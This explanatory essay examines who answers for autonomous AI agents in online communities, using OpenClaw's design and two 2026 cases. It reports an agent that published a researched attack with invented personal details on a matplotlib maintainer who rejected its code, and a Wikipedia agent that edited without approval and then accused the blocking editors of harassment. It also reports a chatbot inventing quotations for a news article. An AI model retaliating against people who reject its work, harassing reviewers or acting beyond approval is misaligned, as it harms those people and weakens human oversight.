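# Who answers for an AI agent that takes part in an online community on someone's behalf

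## Background: how an agent comes to act under someone's name

An AI agent is a program built on a language model that chooses and carries out a series of actions, such as sending messages, editing files or publishing posts, without a person directing each one. The person who sets up and runs an agent is its operator. During 2025 and 2026, operators began to run agents in online communities that people had built for one another, including software projects that anyone may contribute to, Wikipedia, mailing lists and the review of scientific papers. When an agent posts something wrong or insulting, the other members want somebody to answer for it, but the operator may never have seen the post.

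### What an agent consists of

A language model by itself only produces text. To turn it into an agent, a developer wraps it in a program that runs a loop. The program sends the model a text containing instructions, the conversation so far and a list of tools. The model outputs either a reply or a request to use a tool, such as to read a file, run a command or fetch a web page. The program carries out the request, adds the result to the text and sends it all back to the model, repeating this until the model replies without requesting a tool. One sentence from the operator can set off dozens of actions. Each depends on the result of the one before, so the operator cannot know in advance what they will be.

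OpenClaw, a free program for running such agents, is a convenient example, partly because the agent that attacked a software maintainer in a blog post in February 2026 ran on it. The Austrian programmer Peter Steinberger first published it in November 2025. According to OpenClaw's own chronicle, it had several earlier names, including Warelay, Clawd and Moltbot, and became OpenClaw on 30 January 2026. In the OpenClaw blog post announcing the name, Steinberger described a weekend project that had just drawn two million visitors in a week. The program runs on the operator's own computer or rented server, and its model can come from any of several companies. The operator talks to it through a chat app such as WhatsApp or Telegram.

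Much of the difference between an OpenClaw agent and a chatbot comes from a folder of plain-text files. According to OpenClaw's documentation, the program copies several of them into the model's instructions at the start of a session. AGENTS.md holds operating rules, USER.md holds facts about the operator, and SOUL.md describes who the agent is and how it should behave. The default text in OpenClaw's *SOUL.md template* includes the instruction "Have opinions" and ends with "This file is yours to evolve". The agent may rewrite the file but must tell the user if it does. OpenClaw's developers also offer a ready-made prompt that an agent can use to revise its SOUL.md so that it contains strong opinions and no rules that sound corporate. They warn in OpenClaw's personality guide that the tone of public replies must still suit the place. The persona an agent presents to strangers may therefore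 be partly the operator's work, partly a default that the operator never read, and partly the model's own revision.

The model keeps nothing from one session to the next, so the agent writes notes to memory files, which the program supplies to it later. The agent can also start without a message. A scheduled check, which OpenClaw calls a heartbeat, starts a new turn every 30 minutes by default, and the standard checklist for these turns includes email, the calendar and mentions on social media. OpenAI's *Automations*, the guide to scheduled tasks in its coding agent Codex, also describes this kind of recurring scheduled turn.

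The agent also needs an account. On GitHub, the website where many software projects keep their code, the operator gives the agent an access token, a long string that works as a password. OpenClaw's *GitHub integration*, an add-on from the program's public catalogue, needs a token with permission to read and write files, discussions and proposed changes. GitHub attributes whatever the agent does with a personal token to the account that issued it. That account may be the operator's own, under their real name, or a new one made for the agent. Other members can't tell from an ordinary username whether a person or an agent is acting.

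### From an instruction to a public post

An open-source project publishes its code and lets strangers propose changes to it. Someone who finds a fault or wants a feature opens an issue, which is a public note in the project's list of things to do. Someone with a solution opens a pull request, which is a proposed change to the code. A maintainer, often a volunteer, reads the pull request and decides whether to accept it.

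Suppose an operator tells an OpenClaw agent, "Help out with the open-source projects I use." OpenClaw has a skill for this kind of work. The Australian research centre ADM+S explains that skills are small packages of instructions, scripts and reference files for recurring tasks. This skill turns issues into pull requests, and the copy in SkillsMP's *gh-issues* describes the procedure in enough detail to show where a person can intervene.

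1. Before anything happens, the operator decides what the token permits. A token without write access makes publication through that account impossible. ClawHub's *Security audit*, a check of the skill by OpenClaw's own registry, recommends a token limited to the projects the operator has in mind.

2. The agent fetches open issues, ten by default, and skips any that already have a pull request. An operator who has chosen a trial run gets the list and nothing more. Otherwise the agent asks which issues to take on, and the operator can pick some or cancel. Two settings, one for skipping confirmation and one for scheduled runs, remove this question, and ClawHub warns that the agent may then produce many pull requests with no check on each issue.

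3. Up to eight background workers, each a further run of the model, write the fixes and test them. An operator who happens to be watching can interrupt or redirect the work by message.

4. The same workers then publish the changes and open the pull requests. The procedure has no step at which a person reads a change before it becomes public. An operator who answered "all" in the previous exchange approved a choice of tasks and saw none of the resulting text.

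5. Afterwards the agent can keep watch, every five minutes by default, and answer the maintainer's comments with new code and written replies. The operator can still withdraw the pull request, revoke the token, or disable the schedule with a single command. By then the maintainer may have spent an evening on it.

An agent's code must pass one more check, a maintainer's approval, before it enters the project, but a comment or blog post is public as soon as the agent sends it.

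An operator who wants control over publishing can get it from a different part of the program. OpenClaw's *Exec approvals* describes a setting that makes the software wait for a person's approval before every command and refuse the command if it can't reach anyone. The current default is full access with no prompts, and an earlier copy of *Exec approvals* also describes running without approval as the default "unless you tighten it explicitly". Neither page shows which settings any particular agent used in early 2026, but an operator might leave the prompts off so that the agent can work overnight without waiting for permission.

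The default operating rules also contain requests for restraint, but in both versions discussed here these are only instructions to the model, which will usually follow them, and no mechanism stops a post if it does not. In an earlier version of OpenClaw's *AGENTS.md*, the agent was to ask first before "sending emails, tweets, public posts" or doing anything else that left the machine. Yet the same file let the agent commit and push its own changes without asking, although pushing sends them to another server. Under the current *AGENTS.md template*, the agent can post freely on the user's behalf where the user asked for it, and has to ask first only before public acts "the user did not request". The model therefore has to interpret whether "help out with the projects I use" requests a particular pull request.

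### Four modes of contribution

People arguing about AI in these communities often misunderstand one another, because "AI contribution" covers both a spelling check and an unattended program. *Regulating the Machine Contributor* (Manita and Amari, 2026), which compares six open-source organisations' rules, calls this merging of categories the most common source of error in such policies and separates four modes of contribution. A pull request that corrects "recieve" to "receive" in a project's documentation can illustrate the distinction.

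In an *AI-assisted human contribution*, a reader notices a misspelling on a project's page, asks a chatbot whether the sentence has other mistakes, corrects the word and submits the change. In an *AI-generated contribution*, the reader pastes the page into the chatbot, looks over the corrected version it returns and submits that. Manita and Amari use this label to describe where the text came from; a person still reviews and submits it. In a *semi-autonomous agent contribution*, someone tells an agent to look for spelling mistakes. The agent downloads the project, finds the word, prepares the pull request with its description, and waits for the person to submit it. In an *autonomous agent contribution*, a scheduled check starts the agent, which comes across the project and opens the pull request itself, and the operator finds out later or not at all.

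A maintainer may receive the same one-line change from a person who spotted a misspelled word, a person who looked over a chatbot's version, or an agent whose operator was asleep. The difference matters when the change is wrong. Suppose it corrects "recieve" in the documentation, but "recieve" is the name of a command that a programmer misspelled years ago and nobody can now rename without breaking other people's software. The correction will mislead every reader who copies it. If the maintainer asks whether the contributor tried the example, the person who spotted the word can answer. The person who looked over the chatbot's version probably can too, if they did more than glance at it. The operator who was asleep cannot, and any reply comes from the program that made the mistake.

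In the sense that matters to most communities, assistance covers the first two of these modes, provided that the person has reviewed the text and can defend it. Delegation is the autonomous mode, in which an agent decides what to contribute and no person approves each act. The semi-autonomous mode, in which a person must approve an act before it takes effect, is by far the hardest to classify in practice. Someone who approves forty pull requests in ten minutes, for example, has not judged any of them. Manita and Amari define the autonomous mode by the absence of "meaningful per-action human approval", so their definition depends heavily on what counts as "meaningful". The OpenClaw procedure described above fits neither description well, because its operator approves the issues but never the submissions.

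### Three questions inside "accountable"

Manita and Amari observe that contributor agreements in open-source software assume a person who can vouch for where a contribution came from, answer reviewers' questions and bear responsibility for what follows. As long as one person did the work, nobody had much reason to ask about these separately, and the word "accountable" covered all of them. When an agent is involved, they become at least three separate questions.

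Asking who answers for an agent's act raises three questions. The first is whose judgment the act expresses. When an agent corrects "recieve" in other people's documentation, the model decided that the spelling was a mistake, while the operator decided only to let the agent edit there. The second is who must explain the act and respond to objections. This is answerability, and it requires somebody who is both able and obliged to reply. The third is who must repair the harm or bear the penalty. That may mean a ban from the community, or liability if the law requires compensation or punishment.

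*Security, Privacy, and Ethical Risks in OpenClaw* (2026) gives an example in which a user asks the agent to "organize project materials and send an update", and the agent sends confidential material to the wrong people. The paper argues that responsibility becomes hard to assign because the fault may lie in the vague instruction, the agent's planning, the add-on that retrieved the documents or the settings that allowed the message out. That seems right about judgment, which is spread across several places here, but much less convincing about answerability. The recipients know whose assistant wrote to them, and they can expect that person to find out what happened, since OpenClaw saves a transcript of each session. A full account of how the leak happened would still not settle who should pay for it.

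An operator can owe an explanation for a decision they did not make, or give a good explanation and still owe nothing. OpenClaw's operating rules make a related distinction within the program. The agent must record an owner for each session, but ownership "records responsibility, not authorization". The record grants no permissions, and it is kept on the operator's side, where a maintainer on GitHub cannot look it up.

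### Why communities want a person behind the account

Online communities have long accepted strangers and pseudonyms, so learning legal names isn't their main reason for wanting a person behind each account. One reason is the effort a person puts in. Preparing a change to someone else's software used to take longer than glancing at the result, and a stranger who had taken the trouble probably meant well. Manita and Amari argue that AI makes contributions easier to produce but doesn't make trustworthy human review any easier. Effort matters for courtesies too, since people value a thank-you letter largely because someone took the time to write it. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) recalls that in December the agents of AI Village, a public experiment with AI agents, sent prominent open-source developers unsolicited "acts of kindness", which he describes as time-wasting spam.

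This argument has limits. A maintainer can check most spelling corrections at a glance, so it would be odd to refuse a correct one because it has no human author. The case for requiring a person gets stronger as contributions get harder to check. It is strongest where the reviewer has to take something on trust, such as a claim to have tested the change on a machine the reviewer does not own.

Reputation and sanctions work because members have something to lose. Contributors with a long record of good work get a quicker and more generous reading, and a ban hurts because it destroys that record. An operator who lets an agent post from their own established account risks as much as any other member, but one who creates a new account for the agent risks almost nothing and can replace it the same day. Scott Shambaugh, the maintainer whom the OpenClaw agent attacked, wrote in February 2026 that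 whoever deploys an agent is responsible for it in theory, but that in practice it is impossible to find out whose computer it runs on.

Maintainers also spend more time correcting newcomers than any single contribution would justify, because some newcomers learn and later take on part of the work. Many projects set aside easy issues to help newcomers learn. Manita and Amari report that the compiler project LLVM does not allow contributors to use AI tools on these issues. An agent can retain corrections to some extent. Under OpenClaw's default rules, for example, it is supposed to write any lesson into its own instruction files. Those files are stored on one computer, where they may keep that agent from repeating the mistake. But the project gains another reviewer only if the operator also reads the correction and decides to take part in person.

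## The matplotlib case: an agent attacks the maintainer who rejected its code

Matplotlib, a free library for drawing charts in the programming language Python, also sets easy issues aside for newcomers. In February 2026 an OpenClaw agent using the name MJ Rathbun and the GitHub account crabby-rathbun submitted code for one of these issues. Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer maintainer, rejected the code, and the agent published an attack on his character. Most of the evidence comes from Shambaugh's series of four blog posts, *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, which ends with extracts from a statement by the agent's anonymous operator. The operator said nobody told the agent to attack anyone. Shambaugh could not confirm this, and whose judgment the attack expressed depends on whether it is true.

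### A rejected pull request

Shambaugh had noticed that matplotlib would run slightly faster if it combined columns of numbers using a different function in NumPy, the numerical library it relies on. In the second post of the series, he explains that he spent longer writing up the issue, describing the solution and measuring the gain than he would have needed to make the change himself. He did this so that a beginner could make a small but real improvement with the maintainers' help, and the issue carried the label "good first issue".

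The agent's pull request, number 31132, made the replacement in three files. In its own log of the affair, *Two Hours of War* (Rathbun, 2026), the agent reported that the change cut the running time from 20.63 to 13.18 microseconds, a saving of 36 per cent. Shambaugh closed the request without a technical review. In his comment, which the blogger DeepakNess reproduced in *OpenClaw bot shames a matplotlib maintainer*, he pointed out that the contributor's website identified it as an OpenClaw agent and that the issue was for human contributors. Matplotlib also had a general rule that a person who understands new code must vouch for it.

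About half an hour later the agent commented on the closed request with a link to a blog post. According to Willison, the comment ended, "Judge the code, not the coder. Your prejudice is hurting matplotlib." The post, *Gatekeeping in Open Source: The Scott Shambaugh Story*, ran to about 1,100 words. The agent had searched Shambaugh's record on GitHub and found at least seven accepted changes of the same kind, one of which gave a 25 per cent speedup. It compared that figure with its own 36 per cent and accused him of hypocrisy. It also claimed that AI threatened him, that he was insecure and that he wanted to protect his "little fiefdom". Shambaugh says it had also looked up personal information about him elsewhere on the web and presented invented details as fact. He had closed the request because of who the issue was for, so the comparison of speeds did not address his reason.

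In *Two Hours of War*, Rathbun lists the attack as completed work under the heading "Counterattack", next to notes on a faulty file path and a wrongly formatted link. One lesson it records is that research into a contributor's history is "weaponizable". Its plans include watching for Shambaugh's response, possibly appealing to the other maintainers, and collecting more incidents "to build a case for AI contributor rights".

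Some readers asked why Shambaugh hadn't accepted faster code. The maintainers later concluded that the speed gain was too fragile and varied too much between machines to be worth the effort, so they would not have merged the change from anyone. A commenter on Shambaugh's blog replied that a human beginner would then have wasted their time too, and that rejecting the code on technical grounds would have avoided the quarrel. The commenter has a point, because a project should want its beginner issues solved. But the maintainers reached their technical verdict only after Shambaugh closed the request, so he could not have cited it then.

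Accounts of the dates differ slightly. The agent's posts are dated Wednesday, 11 February. In his third post, Shambaugh uses the account's GitHub records to show that it was active without a break from Tuesday evening to Friday morning, with the attack eight hours in. The pull request was therefore closed late on 10 February or early on 11 February, depending on the time zone. Mossdorf's *WTF*, a report for the German news site heise, puts the closing on Wednesday and Shambaugh's "peculiar situation" on Thursday, which could suggest that the agent took a day to retaliate. The half-hour gap on the pull request rules that out. By Thursday, 12 February, Shambaugh had published his first account, and Willison (2026) had linked to it.

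### An apology and six more days

Shambaugh replied on the pull request that a public accusation of prejudice was a wholly inappropriate response to having a request closed, and would normally earn an immediate ban. He held off on a ban because he knew of no precedent and wanted to see what happened. He suggested that an agent that disagreed with a decision could start by asking for an explanation in a comment. He couldn't tell how closely a person had supervised the agent, but he held whoever had deployed it responsible for its conduct either way.

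The agent replied in the thread and published an apology, also dated 11 February. In the copy on the reference site Longterm Wiki, the agent admits that it "crossed a line" and correctly explains that matplotlib closed its submission because the issue was reserved for new human contributors. But the attack stayed online, which made the apology less useful to Shambaugh because anyone who searched for his name could still find the accusations.

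The agent carried on with other projects. *Afternoon Ops* (Rathbun, 2026), a log timed at 11:37 that night, records that it looked for small repairs to make and found a bug in PyMatGen, a materials science library, and a documentation task in AiiDA, another scientific project. It had also tried to open an account on GitLab, a competitor of GitHub. *Evening Ops* (Rathbun, 2026), a second log from the same date, records that the agent had pushed corrections to AiiDA and the chemistry package PySCF and checked its open pull requests for new comments. Other maintainers were therefore reviewing its work while Shambaugh was still trying to find out who ran it.

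Shambaugh estimated that about a quarter of the comments he saw online took the agent's side, generally where someone had linked directly to its blog rather than to his account or the full thread. He had spent hours on the day of the attack drafting his reply, and he thought he was unusually well prepared because he already knew how OpenClaw worked and had removed his personal details from commercial databases. The Casualty Actuarial Society's later profile, *The STEM Hero at the Front Lines of the AI Revolution*, describes the harm to his privacy as tremendous.

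The operator posted their statement on the agent's blog about 17 February, six days after the attack. The Decoder's *The operator behind the AI agent that defamed an open-source developer* also dates the statement to mid-February. Shambaugh asked the operator to shut the agent down and asked GitHub to keep the account in place as a public record. The account had been inactive for a day when he published his fourth post. The operator never explained why they had let the agent run for those six days.

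### An article with invented quotations

While the operator was still silent, the technology site Ars Technica published an article about the attack. Nobody there had contacted Shambaugh, but the article quoted him, supposedly from his blog. The quotations included a warning he had never written, that agents could research people and publish personalised stories about them in large numbers. It was close enough to his own views that a reader would have had no reason to doubt it.

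Shambaugh's blog blocks AI programs from reading its pages. He guessed that a reporter had asked a chatbot for quotations from it, that the chatbot had made up plausible ones, and that nobody had checked them. On Friday 13 February a member of Ars Technica's staff said in its forum that the site had pulled the article and was investigating. Within days Ars Technica admitted in a brief statement that the quotations came from an AI tool, and its senior AI reporter apologised and took responsibility.

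Ars Technica's retraction notice said the story "did not meet our standards," which some readers took to mean that the attack itself was in doubt. Shambaugh asked the site to restore the text and state exactly what had been wrong with it. He thought the affair otherwise showed accountability working as it should. The site had a name and a reputation to protect, and the more than 1,300 people who commented on its statement knew whom they were angry with and why. By contrast, Shambaugh had by then been writing for days to the agent's operator without knowing whether the operator was reading.

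### What the operator says they did

The operator described the project as "a kind of social experiment". They wanted to see whether an agent could contribute to scientific software with little help, and gave it the broad goal of finding bugs in science-related open-source projects, fixing them and opening pull requests. They told it to create and manage its own scheduled tasks for nearly everything, including checking for mentions of its name, looking for new projects, submitting code and responding to issues. They also told it to set up a website and blog often about its work and its dealings on GitHub, so they could read updates when they liked instead of receiving messages.

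In the extracts that Shambaugh reproduces, the operator says they supervised the agent with replies of five to ten words. Typical messages were "what code did you fix?" and "any blog updates?" When the agent reported that someone had commented on a pull request, the operator usually answered with something like "you respond, dont ask me". They say they did not tell the agent to attack Shambaugh and did not review the post before it went up. When the agent later reported the negative reactions, the operator replied only "you should act more professional".

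One line of the operator's statement, as Shambaugh reproduces it, says "I did tell it what to say or how to respond", which contradicts the rest. The operator almost certainly left out a "not", because the line comes between two denials in a passage with several other errors. The omission is unfortunate because nobody else can check whether the operator told the agent what to say.

The message "you respond, dont ask me" is perhaps the most revealing detail in the operator's statement. The agent was bringing maintainers' comments to its operator, at least some of the time, so the operator had regular opportunities to decide how to answer them but left the decision to the agent. The operator doesn't say whether the agent reported Shambaugh's closing comment before it wrote the attack. If it did, and received the usual answer, then the operator had a chance to decide how to respond to that comment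 and declined.

The operator took more care to protect themselves. They ran the agent on a virtual machine, a simulated computer isolated from their own, and gave it separate accounts so that it couldn't leak their personal data. They also switched between models from several companies so that no one company could see everything the agent was doing. Shambaugh had asked in his first post which model the agent used. It used several, so it's still unclear which one wrote the attack.

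### The persona file

The operator also shared the agent's persona file, SOUL.md. It opens with a statement that the agent is important, followed by "Your a scientific programming God!" Its "Core Truths" include instructions to have strong opinions, call things out, and swear where swearing would work. Two others seem closest to what happened. "Don't stand down" instructs the agent to insist when it is right and not to let humans or AI "bully or intimidate" it. "Champion Free Speech" instructs it to always support the US First Amendment.

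These instructions would give a model some reason to treat a closed pull request as intimidation and to answer it in public. But on any ordinary reading, the attack broke two other instructions: "Don't be an asshole", which opens "The Only Real Rule", and "charm over cruelty", which appears in the line about calling things out. However, the rule ends by allowing everything else, and it gives no example of the conduct it forbids. An agent that has classed a maintainer's decision as discrimination may well denounce the maintainer without classing the denunciation as bad behaviour.

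The file contains no instruction to retaliate, and Shambaugh found its plainness most remarkable. Getting a model to misbehave usually requires tricking it past its safety training with elaborate role-play or strings of odd symbols. If the operator's account is true, a few sentences of ordinary English were enough here. Theahura, a blogger whom Shambaugh quotes, thought the lines about being a god and about free speech might have provoked the attack, but called the configuration as a whole "very tame".

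It is harder to tell who wrote the lines. Since the agent could edit the file too, the operator could not say when "Don't stand down" and "Champion Free Speech" were added or changed. They supposed that the agent had picked up some of its character on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents to which they had connected it early on. But the free-speech line refers to the "1st ammendment", and Shambaugh cites that misspelling, along with "Your a scientific programming God!", as a sign of human writing. Language models seldom misspell common words unless they are copying someone. The agent may have copied the phrase from a message or from another member of Moltbook, but the simpler explanation is that the operator typed it and forgot.

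Other lines may come from neither of them. The sections on strong opinions and on avoiding "sterile corporate praise" are close to what the ready-made prompt from OpenClaw's developers would produce. Shambaugh noticed that many lines read like AI writing and took this as some evidence that the agent had edited itself, but the operator could equally have generated those lines by running a single command on the first day.

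It is also unclear which version of the file the model was using on the night of the attack. The operator shared the file six days later, after the agent had apologised and received its one piece of criticism. The agent published its own copy that week in a farewell post, *My Internals – Before The Lights Go Out*. That copy matches the operator's except that the last several lines are missing, so the operator probably didn't invent the file for the occasion, though they could have supplied both copies. Neither copy shows what the file contained on 11 February. Shambaugh had asked for the file's history, which might have settled the matter, but the operator supplied only a snapshot.

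### Did a person steer the agent?

In his fourth post, Shambaugh gives odds for three explanations of the attack. He puts 75 per cent on the agent having written and published it without the operator's instruction, review or approval. He puts 20 per cent on the operator having ordered the attack, or foreseen it and approved it, and 5 per cent on a human pretending to be an agent, who either wrote the attack or manually prompted a chatbot to write it.

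The evidence against a human impostor is strong. The account was active at regular intervals, day and night, for 59 hours, during which it submitted the code, published the attack and apologised. It produced researched posts of about a thousand words back to back, faster than anyone could have written them by hand. The prose is typical of a language model, with bold type, lists, short lead-in questions and an even level of drama throughout, whereas the operator's statement rambles and contains spelling mistakes. The agent's posts also use straight apostrophes, while the statement uses the curly ones that a word processor inserts. As evidence for an impostor, Shambaugh cites the novelty of the attack and an early study from Tsinghua University that attributed an estimated 54 per cent of activity on Moltbook to humans posing as bots. He notes that the figure may include people who merely prompted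 their agents, in which case it would support a different explanation, that a person prompted the agent to attack.

This evidence does little to rule out an operator who told the agent to write the post. Someone could type "write a blog post about this guy" in five seconds and leave, and the agent's activity on GitHub would look exactly the same. The speed and regularity that rule out a human author would be normal for an agent whether or not a person had prompted it.

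Shambaugh has to rely on motive and testimony to choose between those two explanations. The agent apologised and attacked nobody else, which would be odd if the operator had wanted to provoke people. The attack stayed up after the apology, as though nobody were minding the blog. There was little reason to expect that a quarrel over a NumPy function would become famous, and the operator did eventually come forward when they could have stayed silent. The agent also stated, in a comment on its website's code, that the operator told it not to waste effort on arguments with maintainers only after the incident. Shambaugh advises against putting much weight on that comment, because it also makes it seem that the agent deployed itself and gave itself the guidance. That caution seems right, because an agent's statement about its own history is generated text that depends on whatever notes the program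 supplied.

The argument that the operator directed the agent starts with the operator's conduct. They hid their identity and waited six days before offering what Shambaugh calls a half-hearted apology. They could message the agent throughout the 59 hours and could post on its blog, as they did with their statement. OpenClaw was attracting enormous attention at the time, and an operator might have wanted some of it. They might also have had a financial motive, since somebody created a cryptocurrency called RATHBUN an hour or two after the story took off on the forum Hacker News, but Shambaugh thinks outside opportunists are more likely to have created it.

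Some of his readers thought that 20 per cent was far too low. One of them, Évelyne, found the attack too different from the agent's other posts, which mostly concern bugs and website maintenance. She suggested that the operator was playing a character through the agent. The operator would then have taken a rejection based on what that character was personally, and could retaliate while posing as the agent. In her experience, models failed to keep up much simpler characters. The tone did change, but after an unusual event, and *Two Hours of War* combines the quarrel with the same sort of technical housekeeping that fills the other logs. Her point about keeping up a character is weaker, because the model receives the persona file again at each session.

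A better objection concerns what models will write when asked. Shambaugh had observed that ChatGPT and Claude refuse to write such a piece when someone asks on their websites, whereas this agent wrote one. A commenter called ag answered that nobody would phrase the request that way. A person would ask for an emotional response to discrimination, and a model might well supply one. If so, the piece is no evidence of whether a person requested it. Another commenter pointed to a detail suggesting that the agent acted on its own. Shambaugh had cited the agent's website as his reason for closing the pull request, so the website was a natural place for a program to respond.

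Shambaugh's ranking is reasonable, but the 75 per cent depends heavily on the word of someone he can't identify. His only logs are of what the agent did on GitHub. The operator could probably have used OpenClaw's session transcripts to show what they typed on the night of 10 February, though even a published transcript would need some proof that nobody had edited it. The AI Incident Database's *Report 6894* (2026) files the case under a heading that includes the word "allegedly".

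### What the operator chose and what the model supplied

Shambaugh thinks the exact degree of autonomy matters little to most people. If a person steered the agent, harassment now takes little effort and is hard to trace. If nobody did, software can, without being told to, attack someone who gets in its way. Both possibilities are bad for the next target. But the degree of autonomy matters a good deal for deciding whose judgment the attack expressed, and ag was right to press the point. An operator who ordered the post made the decision and used the agent to write it up, so nobody would need to ask whether the agent had acted as its operator would have.

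If the operator's account is accurate, they chose the goal of repairing scientific software, let the agent answer maintainers without consulting them, and asked for frequent blog posts about its dealings on GitHub. A post about the matplotlib rejection therefore fit that request, and even an agent under OpenClaw's current default rules might have published it without asking. The model would then have supplied the choice of Shambaugh as a target, the charge of prejudice and the theory about his insecurity. The agent's temperament is harder to attribute to either the operator or the model. The operator let the agent run with that persona, but they may not have written every line of the file that defined it, and they apparently didn't know what the file contained from one week to the next.

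The operator probably wouldn't have written the attack themselves. Their messages show little interest in any single pull request, and the only real rule in the persona file, if it was theirs, was against behaving like this. Their conduct afterwards is more ambiguous. Their message "You should act more professional" criticized the agent's manner but included no request to remove the post, and they neither removed it themselves nor stopped the agent. They may have disliked what the agent did without minding enough to undo it, but for Shambaugh the result was much the same as if they had approved.

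The lack of an instruction may or may not excuse the operator, but they had considered what might go wrong. They wrote that, at worst, maintainers could close the pull request and block the account. This covered the code but overlooked the blog, where Shambaugh could not take anything down. If OpenClaw's approval setting had been on, the command that published the attack would have waited for the operator's approval. Instead, the operator planned to read the blog afterwards and had a standing reply for when the agent did ask.

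## The Wikipedia case: an agent that chose its own articles

A few weeks after the attack on Shambaugh, another OpenClaw agent began writing articles for the English Wikipedia as TomWikiAssist. Wikipedia's long-standing rules for automated editing require the person behind a program to get approval for its task in advance and to answer for its mistakes. This agent's operator, a software engineer called Bryan Jacobs, had no approval, and editors blocked the account. Jacobs later spoke to reporters under his own name, which MJ Rathbun's operator never did, so readers can compare his version of events with the agent's.

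### The articles and the block

According to The Wikipedian's *TomWikiAssist*, the most detailed account of the case, the agent started editing in the first week of March 2026, mostly on AI safety and long-term forecasting. The agent wrote articles called Long Bets, Constitutional AI and Scalable Oversight. Al Jazeera's *روبوت يحرر الموسوعة*, an Arabic report on an interview with Jacobs, also mentions an article on holonic manufacturing, a way of organising factories. Volunteers known as patrollers review every new Wikipedia article. *TomWikiAssist* describes Long Bets as a competent summary, formatted well enough to pass a casual review but not an expert's.

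Patrollers recognised that a language model had written the prose and flagged it on 6 March. According to ForkLog, an editor called SecretSpectre noticed first and contacted the account, which immediately admitted to being an AI. The agent then put a notice on its user page, "This account is operated by an AI agent", and promised there to take responsibility for the accuracy and sourcing of everything it added. An administrator named Lebleu, who edits as Chaotic Enby, blocked the account for running a bot without approval.

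A blocked account can usually still edit its own talk page, where other users leave messages. Less than a week later, Lebleu asked the agent there what it was for. It answered at length the next day and gave the full name of the man it said was its operator. Editors also tried twice to stop the agent by technical means, but only the first attempt worked.

The agent responded by adding a section to its talk page with "Conduct concerns" in the title. It accused an editor of incivility for calling it a "clanker", an insulting word for a robot, and of harassment for interfering with its part in the discussion. It also argued that asking who ran it was an attack on a private individual. Because the block kept it from filing a formal complaint, it asked any uninvolved editor to consider filing one. An administrator then removed its access to the talk page too.

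TomWikiAssist could still write elsewhere, and on 12 March it published *The Interrogation* on its blog. The post calls the block fair but presents the questions that followed as hostile. It leaves out the complaint about the editors' conduct. It names two editors by username and disputes what they did on the talk page, but it is far milder than what MJ Rathbun published about Shambaugh and contains no research into the editors' pasts.

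Accounts conflict on how long the agent edited and how much. In a passage quoted in Gizmodo's *AI Agent Runs the ‘I’m Being Censored’ Playbook* (2026), the agent claims to have edited "for weeks" before anyone flagged it. The Wikipedian's dates put the period at less than a week, and IBTimes UK's *Wikipedia Bans AI Agent for Spamming Articles* (2026) gives the same starting date. The shorter period is more believable, since an agent's statements about its own past are poor evidence. The agent also wrote that it had been editing "at scale", whereas The Wikipedian describes a human pace and volume. Reports name only four articles, though there may have been more. Four articles in a few days is very little for a bot but a lot for a newcomer, and Al Jazeera lists the speed among the things that made editors suspicious.

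### Who decided what

Lebleu asked the agent whether Jacobs had instructed it to edit Wikipedia or whether it had decided to do so itself. In *The Interrogation*, the agent answers that Jacobs had set a general direction and that it had chosen the articles. He had not reviewed the edits before they went live, and he learned about them when the editors did.

That is clear about the articles but vague about what Lebleu had asked. A general direction could have meant editing Wikipedia or just doing something useful online. Jacobs's remarks are more specific. He told 404 Media, as Gizmodo relays, that he had set the agent loose on Wikipedia because "a bunch of important stuff" was missing and he thought it could do a decent job of adding it. Malwarebytes' *Wikipedia’s AI agent row likely just the beginning of the bot-ocalypse* (2026), which also draws on 404 Media, reports that he told it to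 contribute to articles it found interesting. Jacobs described almost the same instruction in his interview with the journalist Bill Adair, which Al Jazeera reports.

Jacobs decided to put an agent on Wikipedia, and the model chose which articles the encyclopedia needed. Jacobs's and the agent's accounts agree, but this is weak corroboration because the agent's only information about its instructions came from Jacobs.

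According to Al Jazeera, Jacobs wanted to find out what would happen if an agent decided for itself what was worth writing about, and the results surprised him, so it makes little sense to ask whether he would have chosen the same articles. MJ Rathbun's operator could at least claim that an attack on a maintainer had nothing to do with repairing scientific software. Jacobs could not claim that an article fell outside his instructions, because he had told the agent to write about anything interesting. One of its articles was about Constitutional AI, a training method from Anthropic, which makes the model the agent ran on. Wikipedia would expect a human editor with that sort of connection to declare it, but apparently nobody had considered whether this agent should write the article.

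The blog posts are harder to attribute. Jacobs told 404 Media that he "might have suggested" that the agent write about its experience on Wikipedia. Gizmodo's conclusion that the agent was acting like a person at its owner's request goes further than this remark supports. Such a suggestion would explain why the agent wrote the posts, but their aggrieved tone could still have come from the model. It would not explain the complaint on the talk page, which came before *The Interrogation*. Still, Jacobs may have prompted the posts, which is a good reason not to treat the blog as evidence of what an agent does unprompted.

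Jacobs was probably following events more closely than the agent's answer suggests. The editor the agent had accused searched the agent's code history on GitHub and found evidence that Jacobs had changed the code during the dispute. If that is right, Jacobs was working on the agent while it answered Lebleu, and could have answered instead.

### What a bot operator owes

The May 2024 version of Wikipedia's bot policy defines a bot as a program that generally makes automated changes and that, once launched, can be assumed to need no further human decisions. An agent that picks its own subjects and publishes without review easily fits this definition, however fast or slowly it edits.

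The policy makes a bot's operator responsible for everything the bot contributes and for repairing any damage. Before the bot makes any edits beyond limited testing, the operator must apply to the Bot Approvals Group, a body of technically experienced volunteers, and state precisely what the bot will do. The applicant should be an editor in good standing with experience of that kind of work. The group usually allows a short trial, during which the operator reviews the bot's edits and fixes its mistakes. Each new task normally needs a new application. The bot must have its own account, with a user page that prominently identifies the operator's account.

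Operators must also reply to questions promptly and civilly, and they should not reply from the bot's account. TomWikiAssist itself replied at length, from its own account, to messages about it, and even promised to take responsibility for its content. But an editor who objects to a bot's work needs to reach someone who can change the bot or switch it off.

Older disputes show how this works when a bot's operator takes part. reframe[Tech] describes HagermanBot, an approved bot that added missing signatures to comments. It worked as intended, but some editors resented having a program enforce how they signed their own remarks. Its operator, Hagerman, altered it whenever a problem arose. Lovink and Tkacz's collection *Critical Point of View* describes another dispute, in which editors kept deleting a nomination statement for a bot. The bot's operator, Tawker, restored the statement under his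 own account and defended it.

The policy's approval rule also applies to slow bots, but much of the rest is written for fast ones. The accepted maximum is twenty edits a minute without explicit approval for more. Large-scale article creation (the suggested meaning is more than 25 or 50 pages) also needs approval. A separate rule on bot-like editing lets administrators stop disruptive edits made at high speed or in large numbers without having to prove that a program made them. An agent that writes a few articles a week stays below all of these limits. An administrator needs some reason to think it is a bot before blocking it as an unapproved one, and TomWikiAssist provided that reason by admitting that it was a bot.

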